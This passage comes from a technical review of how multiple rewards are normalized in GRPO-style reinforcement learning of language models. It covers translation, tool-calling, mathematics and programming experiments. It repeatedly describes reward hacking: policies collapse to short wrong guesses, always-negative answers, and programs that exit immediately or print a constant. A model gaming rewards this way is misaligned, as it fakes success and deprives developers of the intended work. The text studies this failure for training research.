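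GRPO did less harm to the other models. It lowered accuracy for both, but the judge still preferred their translations to those of the untrained models. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy unchanged. The win rates also warrant some caution. MO-GRPO changed each of Qwen's two scores by at most 0.01 and still won 88.8% of the comparisons, so the judge must have responded to something that neither reward measured. Ichihara and colleagues also used no human judges.

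After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's English-to-Chinese translations were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for the wrong language to the readability reward. With this penalty, only 1.2% of the GRPO model's outputs were in the wrong language, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% of MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Fixing the faulty reward therefore removed most of the harm without changing the normalization.

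In the other control, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This also prevented the hacking, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalizing within each group. They caution that fixed values could make training unstable because the spread of scores differs between kinds of text.

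Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a policy almost unchanged. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's learned reward from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36, while MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. They regard staying close to the starting model as the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but it also means training improved the model very little.

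### GDPO and the problem of equal totals

Liu, Dong and colleagues arrived at separate normalization from a different objection to adding first. In their example, a group has only two rollouts and there are two yes-or-no rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages, with a standard deviation that divides by one fewer than the number of rollouts, are:

| Totals of the two rollouts | Adding first | Separate normalization |
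|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

In a group of two rollouts where one earns nothing, adding the rewards first gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between two rollouts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Dr. GRPO also separates the first two rows, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1.0. In larger groups, however, Liu and colleagues count far more distinct sets of advantages under separate normalization than under either form of adding first.

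Their method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), has three steps:

1. For each component k, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives Aₖ.
2. Add the results with their weights: S = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.
3. Normalize S over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts: Â = (S − mean(S)) / (std(S) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

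MO-GRPO stops after the second step. Since S already averages zero in every group, the third step only rescales it, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of components. Liu and colleagues found that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. With a single reward, GDPO differs from GRPO only in scale. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives a scale factor of √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number whose rewards vary. If the rewards are all equal in 44% of the groups, every advantage is 1.34 times as large as under GRPO.

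More distinct advantages are not necessarily better. In *BalCapRL*, a study of image captioning with three continuous rewards, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that when the rewards are added first, two sets of scores with the same total give a rollout the same advantage, provided the other rollouts stay the same. They treat this as a defect and report better captions with GDPO's normalization. But if the weights express what the developer wants, responses with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. Olaleye and colleagues make this point formally by showing that adding first follows the weighted sum of the raw rewards, whereas separate normalization follows a sum whose weights change from prompt to prompt.

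Those changing weights favour whichever reward is rarer in the group. For example, two groups of four answers to a mathematics question might be scored with equal weights for correctness and brevity. In the first group, one answer is correct but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. In the second, two are correct but long, one is wrong but short, and one is wrong and long.

| Type of answer | Adding first, either group | Separate, one correct and two short | Separate, two correct and one short |
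|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | +0.58 | +0.73 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, short | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, long | −1.73 | −1.58 | −1.58 |

Normalizing the two rewards separately gives correct solutions a higher advantage than short wrong guesses when correct answers are rare, but a lower one when short answers are rare. The order depends on the current mix of responses, not on the relative importance of the two rewards.

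Separate normalization also leaves some ties unbroken. If three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the normalized rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every rollout. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO would give this group non-zero advantages where GRPO gives only zeros, but with equal weights only the separate components are non-zero, before they are added.

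### The tool-calling experiment

The main evidence for GDPO's normalization comes from training models to call software tools. A format reward paid 1 if the response had the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the names of the tools, the parameters and their values with the expected ones. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question, and averaged five runs. Accuracy and format on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for this task, were:

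| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without σ | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO leads in accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger. Without the division by the standard deviation, the rate of correct format was 0%. In those runs the correctness reward rose about as high as under GDPO, but the format reward never improved.

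Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The reward ranges suggest a more specific explanation. When all four rollouts in a group have the same correctness score, they can differ only in format, by one point at most, so σ is small. When correctness varies, the totals can differ by several points and σ is larger. Dividing by σ therefore gives groups whose rollouts differ only in format as large an update as the others. Without the division, groups in which correctness varies dominate the batch. The same effect did harm in Wang's household tasks, where it let a tiny prediction reward dominate. Whether the division helps therefore depends on whether the small reward is worth learning.

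In a mathematics run with a length reward, GDPO did better than GRPO on most benchmarks. In a programming run with three rewards, one of which rewarded brevity only in fully correct programs, their pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points on all four benchmarks. GDPO's benefit in that run was in the auxiliary rewards, and its programs failed to compile or crashed less often, by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points.

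### One denominator for every weight

Adding the rewards before normalizing them also makes the weights harder to control. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, examine this when the weights change during training. The developer sets a limit for each unwanted behaviour, such as at most 1% of episodes breaking a rule. The weight on that rule, called a multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it.

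With adding first, a component with weight wₖ enters the advantage with an effective weight of

wₖσₖ / σ

once one expresses the component in units of its own standard deviation. The denominator σ is the standard deviation of the weighted total, so it depends on every weight and on every covariance. Take again two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5. With weights of 1 and 1, their effective weights are 0.20 and 0.98. Doubling the first weight changes them to 0.37 and 0.93, so the second component loses influence although its own weight is the same. With three or more components, the shared denominator rescales all the others alike within a group, so their ratios to each other stay fixed there. But σ changes by different amounts for different prompts, and over a whole batch those ratios can shift as well.

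Under separate normalization, the effective weight is wₖ. Girgis and colleagues' multipliers must sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the rest, but by a known amount. GDPO's final step brings back a shared denominator, but it is the same for the whole batch, so it acts like a change in the learning rate. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces this denominator with one based on the correlations between rewards, but notes that the change can reduce to a common scale correction when the components already have equal variance across the batch.

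Girgis and colleagues first tested the two orders in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery below 1% each. When they added the rewards before normalizing, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and fluctuated strongly, and at one point the order of importance of the goal and the lava reversed. When they normalized each reward separately before adding, the violation rates rose towards the permitted 1% and learning varied less between the five runs.

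They then trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for a scene if the planned route breaks a hard safety rule. On real scenes, the model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning and the following afterwards:

| Weights | Adding first | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Set by hand from the starting model's behaviour | 0.463 | 0.623 |
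| Adjusted during training to meet the limits | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Normalizing the rewards separately before adding them scores higher in every row, and its lead is largest where the weights are very unequal (the hand-set weights ranged from 0.05 to 0.8). But every run with fixed weights ended below the starting model in either order, and adjusting the weights improved scores far more than changing the order did.

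The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, support the same conclusion. The policy was rewarded for correctness, format, integer answers and brevity. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens, and 76.8% were correct. Girgis and colleagues' method also normalizes the rewards separately, but gives correctness more weight whenever it falls below a target. Its answers averaged 257 tokens, and 88.7% were correct. When the same method added the rewards before normalizing them, 73.1% were correct. Separate normalization alone did not stop the policy from sacrificing correctness for brevity.

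### Noise at full size

Separate normalization has a weakness of its own, because it ignores how large a difference is. If a component is nearly saturated and its scores vary only by chance, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes that variation as large as the spread of any other component. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, illustrate this with a group of four rollouts in which the saturated component varies by ±0.05. The scores below have the same pattern:

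| Rollout | Saturated component | Component still being learned | Adding first | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +1.72 | −1.41 + 1.73 = +0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.40 | +1.41 − 0.58 = +0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.66 | 0 − 0.58 = −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.66 | 0 − 0.58 = −0.58 |

Rollout 1 is the only one to make progress on the second component. Adding the rewards before normalizing them ranks it first by a wide margin. Normalizing each reward separately inflates the 0.05 difference to 1.41, so rollout 2 gets the largest advantage even though it was only lucky on the saturated component.

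Adding first can also fail if the real signal is as small as the noise. In He and colleagues' other example, the saturated component varies by ±0.03 and rollout 1 has earned only 0.04 on the new one. The two nearly cancel, so rollout 1 gets an advantage of zero and rollout 2 gets +1.63. Separate normalization would not help here, because the pattern of scores is the same as in the table and the advantages would again be +0.32 and +0.84. Adding first lets noise outweigh the signal only when the two are comparable in size, whereas separate normalization lets it do so whenever the noise is larger than the small constant in the denominator.

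*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's estimated update for a prompt, and the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. All else equal, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so the bound depends on the variance of the total, which remains well spread as long as one component varies. When each component is normalized separately, the bound depends on that component's own variance.

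Separate normalization causes a related problem with yes-or-no rewards, even though they have no fluctuations of ±0.05. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format and eight are correct, including the one with the format error. Under separate normalization, that rollout gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a sum of −2.87, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.74. Adding the rewards before normalizing gives both rollouts −0.88. With equal weights, separate normalization therefore discourages the correct answer with the format error almost four times as strongly as a wrong answer in the right format.

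Dividing each reward by a constant estimated in advance, as in Ichihara and colleagues' control experiment, avoids the inflation. If each reward had a standard deviation of 0.3 when the developer fixed the scale, a fluctuation of 0.05 becomes only 0.17 for the rest of the run. This keeps the main benefit of separate normalization, which is that a reward's arbitrary units don't determine its influence. The evidence for this approach comes from a single translation experiment.

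He and colleagues' own baselines show that the order does not have a consistent effect on accuracy. They repeated the tool-calling task with the same two rewards and evaluated on a newer version of the benchmark:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| 3B | 34.57% | 36.27% | 35.58% |

GDPO leads by 1.3 points on the smaller model, and GRPO leads by 0.7 on the larger, 3B model. These figures average four evaluations of each trained model, so they are weak evidence of how much results vary between training runs. Liu and colleagues' five runs per method are better evidence of that. But GRPO's lead on the 3B model makes it unlikely that separate normalization is reliably better, even on the task its developers chose. On a summarization task with scores for quality and conciseness, where neither component saturated, GDPO did better, scoring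 18.80 out of 20 against GRPO's 18.20. The remedy from He and colleagues is to give less weight to components whose scores have become uniform, and it improved the overall result whether the rewards were added before or after normalizing.

### Many rewards and overlapping rewards

When rewards are normalized separately, the primary reward's share of influence shrinks as components are added. With equal weights and five uncorrelated components, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives correctness an influence of 1/√5, or 0.45. *What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts with variants of GDPO and attributes the first failure, of a plain version with five components, to dilution of the correctness signal. It recommends giving auxiliary rewards only for correct answers. The log is weak evidence because it includes no scores and one of the four runs ran out of memory.

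Overlap between rewards makes the dilution worse. After separate normalization with equal weights, the influence of component i is

(1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

where Zᵢ is the sum of its correlations with the other components and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. Suppose a run has a correctness reward and two format checks that always agree, and that correctness is unrelated to both. Correctness then has an influence of 1/√5 = 0.45, and each format check has 2/√5 = 0.89. In effect the run counts format twice.

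Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this double counting. Their method, WAS-PO, normalizes each component over the batch, then whitens the results, making them uncorrelated while keeping them as close as possible to the originals, and adds them with the chosen weights. In tool-calling runs with three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by just under 4% on average. Accuracy on new problems did not improve, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of whitening, because GDPO normalizes within groups rather than over the batch.

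Whitening can reverse a reward by giving it a negative weight. For two components with weights a > b, this happens to the smaller-weighted one when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. In a mathematics run with these weights, where the correctness and format rewards were nearly identical by construction, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Dropping a duplicate reward is simpler and safer than whitening.

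### What training libraries offer

Developers can choose either order without writing their own code. Liu and colleagues list implementations of GDPO in the training libraries TRL, verl and NeMo-RL. In Hugging Face's TRL, `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` normalizes the rewards before adding them, and `reward_weights` sets the weight of each component. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows both settings in an example with weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for format, and calls GDPO essential when rewards have very different scales or variances. That advice suits rewards with different units, but when a reward has a small variance because the policy has already learned it, normalizing it separately amplifies noise.

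TRL can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, using `scale_rewards="batch"`. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends this setting for reproducing a study that found it more effective than GRPO's usual scaling. With a summed reward, a group whose total rewards differ only slightly no longer gets a full-sized update. The setting does not change the balance between components within a group, so a component with a large spread still dominates there.

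A method's name is a poor guide to what a run computed. The "Dr. GRPO" runs in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment used an older version of TRL, in which the option removed the division by the standard deviation but kept the averaging over response length. Anyone comparing published results therefore has to check separately whether rewards were added before or after normalizing, whether the standard deviation came from the group or the batch, and how the loss treats length.

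## When the easiest reward wins and the task suffers

Normalizing each reward separately stops one from dominating merely because its scores vary more. A reward can still dominate if the policy can earn it more reliably. For example, correctness and brevity have the same scale when both are scored 0 or 1, but brevity can dominate because the policy can learn to keep every response short, even on hard problems it can't learn to solve reliably.

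Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four eight-token guesses, all wrong, and four long solutions, three of them right. Each guess earns 1 for brevity, each right solution earns 1 for correctness, and the failed solution earns nothing. With equal weights, the advantages are:

| Rollouts | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 wrong guesses | +0.38 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
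| Each of the 3 right solutions | +0.38 | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| The failed solution | −2.65 | −0.88 | −1.77 |
| All guesses together | +1.51 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| All solutions together | −1.51 | −0.50 | −0.90 |

Under every rule, a right solution does at least as well as a guess. But the one failed solution pushes the policy away from solving more than the three right ones push it towards solving. The update therefore shifts the policy towards guessing, even though three quarters of the solutions were right and none of the guesses were. If all four solutions had been right, the advantages would all have been zero. In groups like this one, the update can make solving less likely relative to guessing, but never more likely. The next groups are sampled from the updated policy, so they contain more guesses.

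### The two-reward model

Li and colleagues analyse this effect in a model with one prompt, two yes-or-no rewards and three possible behaviours. The first behaviour earns nothing. The second favours the auxiliary reward and always earns it, like a bare guess under a brevity reward. The third favours the primary reward, like a worked solution, but sometimes fails to earn it. The compatibility η is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that the third behaviour earns the primary reward when it does not earn both.

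| Behaviour | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Take a policy that is good at the task, with ρ = 0.9, and rewards that rarely go together, with η = 0.1. A worked solution then earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The average rewards are:

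| | Auxiliary-favouring | Primary-favouring |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Auxiliary reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 primary + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.19 | 0.83 |

Guessing scores 0.09 higher than solving under the plain sum. If the developer's true reward is the weighted reward in the last row, a policy that maximizes the plain sum gets less than a quarter of the true reward it could have had.

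The theorem covers any symmetric rule f for combining the two rewards, meaning that swapping them leaves the result unchanged. The value of f must also never fall when a response earns an additional reward, and it must be higher for one reward than for none. The plain sum meets these conditions. If η and ρ are both below 1, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring behaviour to 1. This holds for any group size of at least two, any step size and any starting policy that gives all three behaviours some probability, including one that nearly always solves the problem.

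The proof first compares the two rewarded behaviours under the same luck. With probability η, both earn both rewards. Otherwise the auxiliary-favouring one earns exactly one reward for certain, while the primary-favouring one earns one reward with probability ρ and none with probability 1 − ρ. A symmetric rule pays the same for one reward whichever it is, so the auxiliary-favouring behaviour never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. Its average lead is

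(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

where f(1,0) is the payment for the primary reward alone and f(0,0) the payment for neither. For the plain sum in the example, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09.

The second step is to show that this lead also holds for the advantages. If the other rewards in the group are fixed, raising one rollout's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage, even though the group's mean and standard deviation also change. The auxiliary-favouring behaviour therefore has the highest expected advantage, and the null behaviour the lowest, whatever mix of behaviours the policy currently produces.

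The last step follows the probabilities over time. The policy holds a score for each behaviour, and a higher score means a higher probability. If behaviour j has probability πⱼ and expected advantage mⱼ, its score changes on average by

α πⱼ mⱼ

per update, where α is the step size. The factor πⱼ means that a common behaviour can gain faster than a rare one with a larger advantage. At 80% null, 19% primary-favouring and 1% auxiliary-favouring responses, for instance, solving at first pulls further ahead of guessing. But the null behaviour keeps losing to the auxiliary-favouring one until it has all but disappeared. Advantages average zero over the policy's responses, so once only two behaviours remain, the one with the higher advantage must have a positive value and the other a negative one. From then on, probability moves from solving to guessing.

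Li and colleagues computed the expected updates exactly for groups of eight, with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1 as above. The starting mix was 50% null responses, 45% solving (primary-favouring) and 5% guessing (auxiliary-favouring). The run looked healthy at first because the true reward rose as solving replaced null responses, but the reward then fell as guessing replaced solving. GRPO took 10,235 updates to reach 99% guessing, and Dr. GRPO took 22,445. The proof covers Dr. GRPO too, because its advantage also rises with a rollout's own reward.

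The proof does not cover separate normalization, because a rollout's advantage then depends on which reward it earned. In the same calculation, MO-GRPO reached 99% guessing soonest, after 7,186 updates. With η raised to 0.2, it settled on solving, but GRPO and Dr. GRPO still ended in guessing. Above a compatibility of about 0.18 (for ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight), MO-GRPO has two stable outcomes, and which one it reaches depends on the starting policy. When it started with 20% guesses instead of 5%, and 50% solutions, it ended in guessing even at η = 0.2.

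### When a takeover is hacking, and how fast it comes

Whether the takeover does harm depends on the true reward. If the developer values the primary reward at w_P and the auxiliary one at w_A, solving is worth more than guessing by

(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

so the takeover counts as hacking when ρw_P exceeds w_A. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, that holds for any success rate above one in nine. On a prompt that the policy almost never solves, the short wrong answer is the better result by the developer's own standard, since it at least saves tokens. If only the primary reward has value, every takeover is hacking unless ρ is zero.

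The theorem concerns where training ends, and a real run may never get there. The auxiliary-favouring behaviour's lead contains the factor (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so it shrinks when the rewards are highly compatible or the task is nearly solved. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, starting from 80% null, 19% primary-favouring and 1% auxiliary-favouring responses, the calculation took a million updates to reach 99% guessing. The analysis also replaces each random update with its average and treats the three behaviours as separate options, but in a language model an update on one prompt changes the responses to all the others.

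The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that guessing and solving have the same chance η of earning both rewards. On many problems, a good solver can answer correctly and briefly more often than a guesser can be right. If the solver earned both rewards 30% of the time and the guesser still 10%, with ρ = 0.9, the plain sum would average 1.23 for solving and 1.10 for guessing. Training under Dr. GRPO, whose expected update follows the average reward, would then favour solving. Whether a brevity reward leads to guessing therefore depends on how much of the task the policy can do within the limit.

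### Brevity and negative answers in mathematics

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard problems from Big-Math for 500 steps, with at most 512 tokens per response. The first auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens, as in the remainder example. The second was 1 for a negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader. About 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a correct response rarely earns the second reward.

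The table shows the share of 1,498 new problems for which at least one of four sampled responses was right (pass@4). All combined runs weighted the two rewards equally.

| Training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, GRPO | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
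| Sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

With the brevity reward, the average response shrank to 9 tokens in every combined run except Dr. GRPO on the smaller model, where it was 29. Training on correctness alone gave averages of 328 and 310 tokens. With the other auxiliary reward, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative, often after a sentence or so that only resembled reasoning. The three rules gave almost the same results, and most gaps between them were within the evaluation noise of about 0.02.

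The collapsed policies had also stopped varying their answers. Qwen3-4B trained with the brevity reward was right 20.7% of the time with one attempt and only 22.0% with four. After training on correctness alone, its accuracy rose from 50.3% with one attempt to 63.4% with four.

The loss shows only against the run trained on correctness alone, which also taught the model to finish within the 512-token cap. Compared with the untrained model, the run looks like a success, since 0.220 is almost three times 0.076. But the untrained model averaged 497 tokens per response, so many of its solutions must have been cut off before the answer, while a nine-token guess at least contains one.

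The untrained models earned the correctness reward more often than the auxiliary rewards. Before training, 5% to 7% of responses were correct, but only 1% to 2% were short and under 1% had a negative answer. Ranking the rewards by how often the starting policy earned them would have made correctness look like the easy one. In the model's terms, how easy a reward is depends on how reliably a behaviour earns it once the policy has found that behaviour, and a fixed template earns the brevity reward every time.

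Several variations did not help either. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse at a coefficient of 0.01 and stopped almost all learning at 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four columns, negative answers on the 4B model. Another version lowered the auxiliary weight whenever more than half of the responses earned the auxiliary reward. The weight reached zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward for the rest of the run, but the results were about as bad as with the plain sum. By then, the rollouts in a group were probably so alike that they nearly always received the same correctness reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

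One of the tested rules is equivalent to the plain sum after GRPO's normalization, so it served as a repeat of the experiment. Its accuracy was within 0.007 of the plain sum's in all four settings, which makes it unlikely that the collapse on these two models was an accident of one run.

### Programs that run fast and do nothing

The programming experiments used the same design with a limit on running time. Li and colleagues kept only problems for which a human solution needs at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. One auxiliary reward paid for programs that took less than 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs do. The other paid for programs that took less than 3, which no correct program in the evaluation managed. Pass@4 on 185 new problems was:

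| Training | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Sum, GRPO | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.132 | 0.391 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |

Here every run that combined rewards ended up scoring below the untrained model. With the 3-millisecond reward, between 89% and 98% of programs exited almost immediately. One program printed a constant without reading its input.

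The 4B model with the 60-millisecond reward is a milder case. Pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.350, but the share of programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution rose from 16.4% with correctness alone to 20.1% with the plain sum and 20.8% with MO-GRPO. That is an improvement for a developer who has no use for slow programs, though most developers would presumably prefer a slow correct program to a fast wrong one.

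### Other models, and some exceptions

The most severe losses came from Llama models trained with the negative-answer reward. These runs used easier problems and allowed 1,024 tokens, so the models were already competent before training. Llama-3.2-3B had a pass@4 of 0.811 before training, 0.939 after training on correctness and 0.081 after training on the sum of the rewards. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.873, 0.926 and 0.075.

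The brevity reward gave less consistent results on the same models. With a limit of 128 tokens, MO-GRPO collapsed to bare answers on both models, but GRPO with a plain sum of rewards did so only on the 3B model. On the 8B model, GRPO kept accuracy between 55% and 62% because the model fit its reasoning into the limit, compared with 76.6% for training on correctness alone. Dr. GRPO collapsed on the 8B model but kept most of its accuracy on the 3B model. Some runs may have avoided collapse because the model could often satisfy both rewards, but the theory does not predict which runs will.

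The effect of an easy reward can also change during training. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, training on the sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards matched training on correctness alone for most of the run, but then accuracy collapsed from about 70% to 4.4%. A shorter run would have counted as evidence that larger models are safe. With a brevity reward for responses under 512 tokens, the same model's median response length dropped from 586 tokens to 9 early on, rebounded and then kept oscillating. The model ended at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

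A collapse can also leave accuracy nearly unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the hard problems, it reached only 20.1% accuracy with the correctness reward alone. With the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, it reached 17.2%, and its median response was 8 tokens. On problems this hard for the model, guessing scores almost as well as reasoning, so a reader could not tell from accuracy alone that the model had stopped reasoning.

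All of these auxiliary rewards were synthetic, and nobody would deliberately reward negative answers or programs that exit within 3 milliseconds. Those settings show what happens when a component has a loophole that conflicts with the task. The brevity and 60-millisecond rewards, which produced the milder results and the exceptions, are closer to what a developer might add. Reports of unplanned cases are harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and devotes a chapter to the collapse of a search agent trained on a linear reward.

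### A 4,000-token limit in mathematics

Liu and colleagues ran a more realistic test when they compared GDPO with GRPO on mathematics. They trained two small DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps on competition problems, with responses limited to 8,000 tokens. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for any response of at most 4,000 tokens, right or wrong.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model earned the full reward for length within about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

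Scores suffered mainly on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. Before training, 91.5%, 85.6% and 71.3% of the three models' AIME responses were over the limit. After GRPO, those shares fell to 10.8%, 2.1% and 2.5%, but all three models scored lower than before training. The last column of the table comes from *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group that used the same training problems and limit for the two DeepSeek models.

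| Model | Before training | GRPO, separate length reward | GDPO, separate length reward | No reward above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | – |

A fall in accuracy may result from the length limit itself rather than from hacking. If AIME problems need more than 4,000 tokens of working, the limit will lower scores, and a developer who set it knowingly has accepted that. The earlier study can roughly separate the two explanations because it had no length reward. A correct response within 4,000 tokens earned 1, and everything else, including a correct response that ran over, earned 0. A short wrong answer therefore earned nothing, whereas with a separate length reward it earns as much as a long correct one.

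With that rule, the two DeepSeek models matched or exceeded their scores from before training while averaging 3,551 and 3,230 tokens per AIME response. So these models' accuracy losses of 6.7 and 5.2 points under GRPO were avoidable, even with the limit.

The separate length reward is not the only possible cause, because the earlier study also normalized rewards over the whole batch. When Liu and colleagues applied the same cut-off with ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's AIME accuracy fell continuously. Batch normalization raised accuracy by about three points at a similar response length. They attribute the decline to noisy advantages, a loss of variety in the policy's token choices, and the many prompts on which no rollout earned any reward. Some of the decline under GRPO therefore comes from the optimization. This explains the 1.5B model's second decline, after step 400, better than hacking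 does, because its length reward was already at its maximum by then and its longest responses were growing.

GDPO is a better comparison because it ends with batch normalization and used several of the same training techniques. It finished 5.0 and 2.5 points below the runs without a length reward. That gap is the best available estimate of the harm from rewarding short wrong answers, but it is rough because the runs still differed in how they normalized within groups and in the length they allowed. The AIME set also has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem.

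A separate length reward could plausibly cause such harm by training the policy to stop early on the hardest prompts. At the start of the cut-off runs, nearly half of the prompts had no rewarded rollout among sixteen, mostly because the responses were too long. The full method discarded those prompts. With a separate length reward, the short responses in a group still score higher than the long ones, even when none is correct. This would also explain why performance suffered most on AIME.

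Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which lost the most, has no matching run. The closest case is an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model whose AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5% under a 6,000-token cut-off without a length reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training problems that were too easy for so strong a model. They restored the score by merging part of the training changes back into the original model, but its AIME responses then grew from 3,867 to 5,013 tokens, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from the shorter answers. A stronger model can probably lose a few points from shortening alone, without exploiting the reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's loss of 9.1 points is more than this comparison would suggest, though its 4,000-token limit was also tighter.

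On the other four benchmarks, most scores held steady or rose. The 7B model's average over all five went from 68.0% to 68.3% under GRPO, while its share of responses over the limit fell from 54.2% to 0.9%. The 1.5B model's average was also almost unchanged, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's fell by about one point. A developer whose users mostly ask easier questions could reasonably consider this a good trade-off. These results are much less extreme than the nine-token guesses in the synthetic experiments, perhaps because most problems can be solved within 4,000 tokens but often not within 200.

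### Which reward the policy learns first

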